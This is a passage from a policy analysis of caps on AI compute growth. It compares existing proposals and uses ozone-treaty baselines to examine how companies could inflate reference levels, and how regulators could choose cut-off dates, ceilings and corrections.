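In his September essay, Amodei outlines three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but his outline doesn't express that rate in terms of compute.

His November sequel proposes a "speed limit", which NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version. A company could double its number of chips during the wait without breaking this rule.

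Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The sponsors' summary, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes no compute limit. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

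Several other proposals do limit compute. The idea is not new, since Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a treaty. These are some of the main versions:

| Proposal | What it limits | How it sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Operations in one training run; chips outside monitored sites | Fixed: 10²⁴ operations; 16 H100-equivalents |
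| Keep the Future Human, an essay | Operations in training; speed when running a model | Fixed, as an example: 10²⁷ operations; 10²⁰ a second |
| AI Futures Project | Compute left for making models more capable | Shares of a company's own compute: at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, for example |
| *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an older forum post | Operations in one training run | A schedule that rises 58% a year |

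(An H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any other chip that can do the same work.)

None of these four bases a company's limit on its own compute in a named reference period. The fixed limits are the same for everyone. The AI Futures Project's shares apply to whatever compute a company has at the time, so they slow progress without capping compute growth. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 to make its models more capable, and if it bought another million, it could use 100,000.

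The forum post comes closest to a growth cap. Its limit rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which is a factor of about 1.58 a year and 100 a decade. The schedule reaches about 4 × 10²⁹ operations in 2050. Counting back at the same rate gives about 6 × 10²⁴ for 2026, slightly more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The schedule has a starting level, but it is the same for everyone, and no company could raise its own limit by using more compute.

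*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the compute that companies use for internal research and development. Companies would remain free to serve customers, and the post argues that such a cap does less harm than taxing AI output or blocking data centres.

Some proposals would let companies trade allowances. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to make AI more efficient, because the cost of compute shuts out academics and small companies and its energy use harms the environment. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, also leaves room for trading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, cap-and-trade would be considered under the plan if production of consumer hardware were heading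 for about twice its current level. Current production would then set the threshold for the scheme, not each company's share. But any trading scheme has to distribute its first allowances, and past use is an obvious basis for doing so.

In January 2025 the Biden administration capped US exports of AI chips to most countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each over three years, not counting chips bought under special licences. The cap did not depend on a country's earlier purchases. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

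Limiting compute also has a weakness that the ozone treaties did not face. Better algorithms let companies train a more capable model with the same number of operations, whereas ideas alone could not make a tonne of CFC-12 cool twice as many refrigerators. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well. Another problem, raised in a reply to *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, is that if training compute grows more slowly than the world's supply of chips, unused capacity builds up and anyone who breaks the rule can jump ahead quickly.

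### Installed chips

A cap on installed chips would limit how much computing capacity a company has, whether or not the company uses it. The regulator would convert the capacity of each type of chip into a common unit, much as the Montreal Protocol weights gases. It would also have to specify the numerical precision at which it counts operations, because an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers.

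A company could raise its recorded figure by buying chips earlier than planned or by keeping old ones plugged in. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. At that price, a company with 10,000 H100s would spend about $156 million to raise its figure by half.

Most of that money would not be wasted, because the company could use the extra chips or rent them out. If it had planned to buy them a year later, buying early would cost about $16 million in interest at 10 per cent, plus whatever it lost by not waiting for a better chip. When customers want more compute than companies can supply, revenue from chips bought early can cover their cost, much as high HFC prices made full production worthwhile for SRF.

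Chips in a warehouse are much less useful than chips that are running. A company short of electricity might still buy chips and store them if the rule counted purchases, so a regulator would do better to count only chips in working data centres.

If the rule credits chips to whoever uses them, a company can also raise its baseline figure by renting chips at the right time, without anyone installing a new one. If the rule credits the owner, cloud companies get the allowance and AI companies that rent from them get none.

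### Operations used in a year

A cap on yearly operations would limit how much computation chips perform. This is closer to the ozone treaties' production limits than a cap on chips would be, which would be like a limit on factory capacity.

Running 10,000 H100s continuously at their theoretical speed gives about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 31.5 million seconds

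Actual use is lower than the theoretical maximum. If the company averages 30 per cent of the theoretical speed, it records about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Raising that average to 45 per cent would increase the recorded figure by half without the company buying more chips.

The extra work would be cheap. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, running all 10,000 chips at full power for a year costs about $10 million. The extra work would cost less than that, while 5,000 more chips would cost $156 million. The company would also lose revenue if it had to turn away customers to do the extra work, but not if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

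Some of the work could be useful. The company could give away access to its models to win customers, or generate text to train later models. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate data early for later use, and a future reference period would give them another reason to do so. The company could also run the same calculation repeatedly, which would produce nothing of value, but an auditor who only counted operations could not distinguish this from useful work. An auditor who checked what the work was for might be able to, but companies would then have to reveal much more about their research.

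Yearly operations are the easiest of the three quantities to inflate with useless activity. China's HFC-32 producers had to find buyers even when they sold at a loss, but a company would need only electricity and idle chips to run useless computations.

### The largest training run

A cap on the largest training run would limit the number of operations used to train a single model. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models and need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide.

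A company could raise its figure by training one model for longer. If 100,000 H100s run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days, and doubling the operations takes another 29. If the company could otherwise rent out the chips for $2 an hour each, the extra 29 days would cost it about $139 million in lost rent.

Longer training usually improves a model, but by less and less, so the company would recover only part of that cost. It would also have to delay experiments and smaller models. But it would have to do this only once, because only the largest run counts. The output cap in the HFC-23 credit scheme had the same flaw.

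The definition of a training run matters as much as the chips. A company might train a model on text, then refine it by rewarding good answers to practice problems that another model generated. It might also restart after a failure. The company would want to count the compute for all of this in the reference period and as little as possible later, so the regulator would have to use one definition for both periods.

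Timing also affects this measure more than the others. A company that finishes a very large run in December may do nothing comparable the next year, even though its capacity has grown. A single-year reference period could therefore give two similar companies very different limits.

### What past records exist

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that compute is fairly easy to detect and count, because large projects often need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. But existing records were not designed for setting allowances, and their quality varies greatly.

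Sales figures give the best evidence on chips. Nvidia reported $102.2 billion of data-centre computing revenue for the year to January 2025, excluding networking equipment. At an average price of $25,000 to $35,000 per H100-equivalent, that is 2.9 to 4.1 million H100-equivalents. The prices are only illustrative, but they show that modest uncertainty about price makes the high estimate 40 per cent larger than the low one.

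Sales figures also don't show which AI company used the chips, since many went to cloud companies. They leave out chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's. Company filings don't provide this information either, because they usually report chips together with land, buildings and power equipment as capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private in 2025, published no such accounts for that year.

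Governments have collected information mainly about large training runs. President Biden's order of October 2023 required American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither rule produced a record of each company's total annual operations.

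Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the most widely used estimates of training compute. It labels an estimate "confident" when it thinks the figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. Scher and colleagues, who chart the compute behind well-known models, note that only some of these models have confident estimates because companies publish so little.

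| Quantity | Main record | Growth | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, worldwide | Chip makers' sales | About 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Epoch AI, early 2026) | About 40% between low and high in the Nvidia example |
| Operations used in a year | Companies' own logs | No public series for each company | Depends on access to the logs |
| Largest training runs | Epoch AI's estimates | 4 to 5 times a year (Epoch AI, 2024) | A factor of 3 to 30 either way |

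The growth rates cover different periods and are not interchangeable. Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if companies put more of their chips into one run or run it for longer. A cap at 58 per cent a year would severely slow growth by either measure.

An error of a factor of 3 is too large for setting a company's allowance. When training runs grow 4.5 times a year, that error equals about nine months of growth. A government that wanted to use a past year as the baseline would have to demand companies' internal records for that year, and a company that knew the purpose would have a reason to report a high figure.

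### Buying before export controls

AI companies have already bought chips early when they expected a restriction. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling a slower version there, the A800. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024.

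The United States restricted the A800 that October, before the 2024 deliveries could begin. A rule that counted orders would have credited the companies with four times as much equipment for 2024 as for 2023, even though the new controls hindered the 2024 shipments.

Something similar happened with the H20, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence on 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that customers had ordered.

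These sales are weaker evidence of stockpiling than the A800 orders. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s because DeepSeek's cheap models had become popular. Demand and fear of controls would both have raised orders, and the sales total doesn't separate the two effects. HFC output in baseline years is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The Chinese buyers also had a different motive from a company trying to enlarge its baseline. They feared losing access to the chips and wanted a supply they could keep using after the controls began, not a claim to a later allowance. Under a growth cap, a company could keep buying chips within its limit, so it would have less reason to hoard them, but an early purchase could also raise its limit in later years. The export-control cases show that large buyers can commit billions of dollars because they expect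 a rule, but not how much a company would spend to get a larger allowance.

A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so supply would limit the world total of AI compute more than it limited China's HFC producers, who had half their capacity idle. When those factories are fully booked, a company that buys more chips in a reference period mostly takes them from its competitors, which raises its share without adding much to the total.

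## Choosing the reference period for an AI compute growth cap

A compute growth cap multiplies the reference level by the same permitted factor every year, so a reference level that is 10 per cent too high makes every later limit 10 per cent too high. The same is true of an HFC baseline, but HFC limits shrink, and the excess shrinks with them. A Group 1 country whose baseline is 10 tonnes too high gets 10 extra tonnes a year during the freeze and 2 a year from 2045. Under a cap that permits compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, 10 extra units in the reference level become 15 after one year, 76 after five and 577 after ten.

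A company with a 10 per cent higher reference level reaches each later limit about three months sooner than it otherwise would, a modest gain in time that never changes.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* includes a cap of roughly this kind. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario as limiting growth in countries' production of robots and compute to a factor of four a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with one of the scenario's authors, give a limit of one doubling a year, though they may mean economic growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, a limit of four would not restrain anyone and the reference level would hardly matter, whereas a limit of two would bind almost at once.

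### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a company's installed compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a cap permits a factor of 1.5, and the company had 100 units at the end of the last completed year (year 0).

| Year | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute without a cap | 16 | 40 | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,562.5 |

The average of the three past years is 52, and the average of the next three is 812.5, or 15.6 times as much. For a chemical growing 10 per cent a year, the second average would be 1.33 times the first. The next table shows how many years of growth at the permitted pace separate each possible reference level from a starting level of 100.

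| Reference period | Reference level | Head start (years of permitted growth) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of years −2 to 0 | 52 | −1.6 |
| Year 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A count six months into year 1 | 158 | 1.1 |
| Year 1 | 250 | 2.3 |
| Average of years 1 to 3 | 812.5 | 5.2 |

The 5.2-year figure holds only if permitted growth starts on the same day under either reference period. If a cap with a reference level of 100 starts growing in year 0, it reaches 337.5 by year 3. A cap that starts at 812.5 in year 3 is then only about 2.2 years ahead, although it also leaves the company without any limit for the first three years. The parties therefore have to agree on both the reference period and the year from which growth counts.

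Inflating the baseline adds much less than ordinary growth does. If the company overbuilds by 20 per cent in year 3, the 312.5 extra units raise the three-year average by about 13 per cent, which is less than four months of permitted growth.

The company could raise its three-year average more by buying early. A tonne of HFC counts only in the year a factory makes it, but a chip installed in year 1 counts again in years 2 and 3. Fifty extra units bought in year 1 raise the average by 50, while the same units bought in year 3 raise it by about 17.

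### What a past year costs

With year 0 as the reference year, the limit two years later is 225 units, while the company would have had 625 without a cap. If the cap takes effect immediately, the company never builds the extra 400 units. If governments agree on the cap in year 0 but enforce it only from year 2, the company has to switch off 400 units, or 64 per cent of its compute, and the limit doesn't reach 625 for another two and a half years.

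Using a past year as the baseline hurts the fastest-growing companies most, as it did with CFCs, but the gaps are now much larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If two companies each started with 100 units, one growing fourfold a year would want 1,600 after two years and one growing threefold would want 900, but the cap would allow each of them 225.

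Governments could soften this without using future years. The simplest remedy is to multiply every company's year-0 figure by the same fixed number. With a multiplier of 2.5, the company in the example gets a reference level of 250, which it cannot raise by building more. The HCFC part of the HFC baseline worked similarly, by adding a fixed share of an amount that was already known. But a common multiplier gives slow-growing companies more room than they need. A company that would have grown from 100 to 120 gets the same 250 as one that would have grown from 100 to 400.

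A regulator could instead count installed chips on the day the government announces the cap. The count would include growth up to that day, and firms could not build new data centres in time to raise it. This method works for chips but not for computing operations, which are totalled over a period.

Even a surprise count needs rules for deciding which compute is in use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute. Its "idle" category includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work, and makes up 7 per cent of compute in the paper's example. With a few days' warning, a company could plug in racks that would otherwise have missed the count.

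The third remedy is a clause for data centres already under contract, modelled on the 1987 clause for unfinished CFC plants. A company could add a site's compute if it had signed the contract before the announcement and finished the site by a deadline, up to a ceiling on its total compute. For example, a company with 100 units installed, 200 under contract and a ceiling of 250 could add 150.

Data centres would be harder to fit into such a clause than CFC plants were. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so both OpenAI and its cloud supplier could claim the same site.

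A data centre also has no fixed output. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year because the chips improved. Each megawatt therefore supplied about a third more compute each year. If a contract specified only megawatts, a site finished two years late could hold almost 1.8 times as much compute as its owner first planned. Counting chips has the same flaw. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65 per cent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The clause would have to fix each site's compute in a common unit on the day of the announcement.

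For a cap on installed chips, counting the chips on the announcement date, with a narrow clause for unfinished sites, would treat fast-growing companies most fairly. For a cap on yearly operations, applying a fixed adjustment to the last completed year's total is easier to run.

### Taking the permitted factor from past growth

Negotiators might also base the permitted growth factor on past growth, for example by letting each company keep growing at its recent pace or a fraction of it. An inflated compute figure for the final year then raises both the reference level and the factor.

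In the example, compute grows from 16 to 100 over two years, which is 6.25-fold, or 2.5 times a year. If the company overstates the last figure by 20 per cent, as 120, growth becomes 7.5-fold, or 2.74 times a year. A limit that starts at 120 and grows 2.74 times a year is 89 per cent too high after five years and almost three times the correct limit after ten.

Even accurate figures can give very different growth factors, depending on the reference period. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A reference period with one year at each rate would give an average of about 3.9-fold a year. After five years, a limit growing at that rate would be about nine times as high as one growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and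 may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The parties to the ozone treaties avoided this problem by negotiating the yearly percentages and writing them into the text. The parties to a compute cap could do the same with its factor.

### The cut-off date

The best treaty precedent for a past cut-off is the Montreal Protocol's use of 1986, which had ended less than nine months before governments signed the CFC limits. CFC use was growing slowly in most rich countries, so the gap did them little harm.

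Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year almost doubles in nine months and grows more than fifteenfold in three years, which is roughly how old the developed countries' 2011–2013 HFC baseline was when the parties adopted it. The cut-off for a compute cap therefore needs to fall within weeks of the announcement, and governments could not wait for complete figures for a year before choosing it.

A recent date is easier for companies to foresee, especially when people are openly discussing limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but named no initial limit or date. That month Larsen and Dean estimated that capping the share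 of compute used to make models more capable at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year.

Neither proposal gives companies a reason to buy chips early, because neither bases its limit on past compute. A growth cap would give them one if the reference date were left open during negotiations, as it partly was in the CFC talks. Governments could announce the reference date first and negotiate the permitted growth factor afterwards.

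Companies would also have to believe that the cut-off date will hold. The Montreal Protocol's 1995 cut-off for funding new plants did not hold. Many AI companies would keep building whatever the date, since they want all the chips they can get, so the main drawback of a late cut-off would be that it includes more ordinary growth.

### One year or several

Developed countries averaged three years for HFCs to smooth out fluctuations, and developing countries averaged four for methyl bromide. With compute, averaging past years also sharply lowers the reference level, from 100 to 52 in the example.

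A count on a single day can depend heavily on the date chosen, because compute often arrives in large blocks. In Epoch AI's series on the largest data centres, Colossus 1, a site in Tennessee, had computing power equal to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by 17 February 2025. If the series captures each step, a count on 31 December 2024 would have credited the site with half as much computing power as a count seven weeks later.

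One compromise is to average the twelve month-end counts of the last year and then multiply every company's average by the same number. At the example's growth rate the average is 68, and a multiplier of 1.47 brings it back to 100. A company that opened a large site in the final month would still get a baseline below its actual count, so it would need the clause for contracted sites.

The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* also excluded from developing countries' baselines any methyl bromide used for quarantine or for treating goods before shipment. A compute cap that exempts some uses should likewise exclude them from the reference level. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent of a company's compute goes to making models more capable. If the reference level included all the company's compute but the cap covered only that 64 per cent, the company could increase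 its covered compute by 56 per cent before reaching the reference level.

### A ceiling on the reference level

A future reference year is less dangerous if the reference level is the lower of that year's measured level and a ceiling set in advance. Developing countries' CFC baselines had a per-person ceiling, and Iceland, Norway and Switzerland proposed capping HCFC baselines at 152 per cent of the 2005 level.

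Suppose a company's reference level is its compute in year 1 or twice its compute in year 0, whichever is lower. The company in the example would have 250 units in year 1 but a reference level of 200, so buying extra chips would not raise its level. A company that started with the same compute and grew 1.8-fold would have 180 units, and could raise its reference level by at most 11 per cent by buying more. This limit is much tighter than the CFC ceiling was for China, whose use per person was far below it.

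A ceiling per person would make little sense for companies, and between countries it would raise a dispute about fairness. A single ceiling for everyone needs no population data, but experts disagree about how high it should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would prohibit models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. These thresholds apply to training a model, so negotiators would have to derive a different figure for a company's total compute.

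### Late entrants

A company with no compute in the reference year would have a limit of zero permanently, because each limit is a multiple of the company's starting compute. A company that started with 5 units would be allowed 38 after five years, while one that started with 100 would be allowed 759. China's HFC quotas also favoured existing producers, since a plant that started later had to get quota from others. But those quotas covered chemicals that were being phased down, while a compute growth cap would divide up a growing industry.

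The same problem arises between countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, in northern China, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Two sites are not enough to compare the countries' total compute. But if a country started with 7 per cent of a rival's compute and both grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take about six and a half years to reach the rival's starting level, and it would still have only 7 per cent as much compute as the rival.

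A compute cap could include an allowance that everyone gets regardless of past use, like the amount per person that the Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries while their controls were delayed. But a company could split itself into ten and claim the allowance ten times, a problem the ozone treaties did not have to solve. The regulator would have to count companies with the same owner as one and watch for independent companies that pool their compute.

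Auctions would also help newcomers. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests risk-adjusted permits for computing power. Governments could use auction revenue to pay for AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies. Companies would gain no permits by inflating their past use, but richer rivals could still outbid a newcomer. Governments would still need a reference level for the total number of permits if they wanted that total to grow from current use.

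### Corrections

The regulator of a compute cap could ask for invoices and customs records, as the parties do for HFC baselines, and compare chip makers' sales with buyers' records.

The dates on those documents would matter more for compute than for HFCs. Epoch AI allows for a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. If the lag is three months, choosing one date over the other changes the reference level by about 26 per cent at the example's growth rate. A company would gain more from choosing the more favourable date than from a 20 per cent overbuild.

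Some buyers also have a reason to hide what they own. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China. A company that left smuggled chips out of its count would get a lower reference level and would have to keep hiding them. To get an accurate count, governments might have to promise not to punish companies for chips they declare, but the United States would probably object that this rewards smuggling.

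Dean and Larsen think that their basic auditing method would not be reliable for companies with a strong reason to cheat. They argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. An error of that size in a reference level equals less than two months of permitted growth. But their method relies on detailed logs, which a company may not have kept for a past year.

The parties would also need a deadline for corrections and a rule for applying them late. An error of 10 units in the reference level becomes an error of 22.5 units in the limit two years later, so the regulator has to correct the reference level and recalculate every limit that follows. Auditors should also be able to start a correction, since companies, like countries with HFC baselines, have little reason to report mistakes that help them.

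### When future years may be worth it

Better data are one reason to choose a future reference period. Epoch AI's public database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. For the remaining compute, a past baseline would depend heavily on records that companies supply when they already know that a higher figure would benefit them. In a future period, auditors could monitor the count from the first day.

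They would not need three years for this. Compute growing 2.5-fold a year rises by about 26 per cent in three months, so a single quarter would allow little growth. A ceiling tied to whatever past data exist would limit that growth further. Many developing countries similarly lacked data on HFCs in 2016, but waiting did less harm because HFC use was growing much more slowly.

The other reason is participation. At Kigali, later baseline years helped bring India and the Gulf states into the agreement. The United States and China are much further from an agreement on AI. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because America must stay ahead of China. Even Amodei concedes that a limit both countries can verify may not be achievable.

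The reference level would be one of the hardest points to agree on. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the United States would object to caps based on what each country has when it signs, and that an equal limit per person would reduce China's lead. This argument covers robots as well as chips, but it fits robots better. For AI chips, the United States would probably favour a cap based on current holdings, and China would ask for later reference years or a limit per person.

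Giving China later reference years would make the United States less secure, and no country gave up security at Kigali. India's larger HFC allowance added to global warming but did not threaten another country's security. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause the development of more capable AI. Either country could secretly break the pause, and the agreement lasts only while the other has time to respond. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

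Growth in compute also weakens the agreement. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project could advance faster and faster. Both countries still gain enough to pay for the necessary monitoring until about month 19. His figures are hypothetical, not estimates of what either country can do, but the reasoning supports a low reference level and a low permitted factor.

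Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to *AI 2040*, in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. By that estimate, if the agreement collapsed when companies were at their limits, the explosion would be more than four times faster with a reference level of 812.5 than with one of 100. *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses doubt that speed is a major cause of the risk, and predicts that people will know more by then about how to make AI safe.

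Later reference years add least to the total compute allowed when they go to countries with little compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units and another country has 7, and both would grow 2.5-fold a year without a cap. With year 2 as its reference year, the smaller country would start from about 44 units, 28 more than a year-0 baseline would allow by then. The same concession would give the leader 400 extra units. The smaller country's government could still divide its limit among companies by their compute in past years, which would avoid a rivalry like the one among China's HFC producers.
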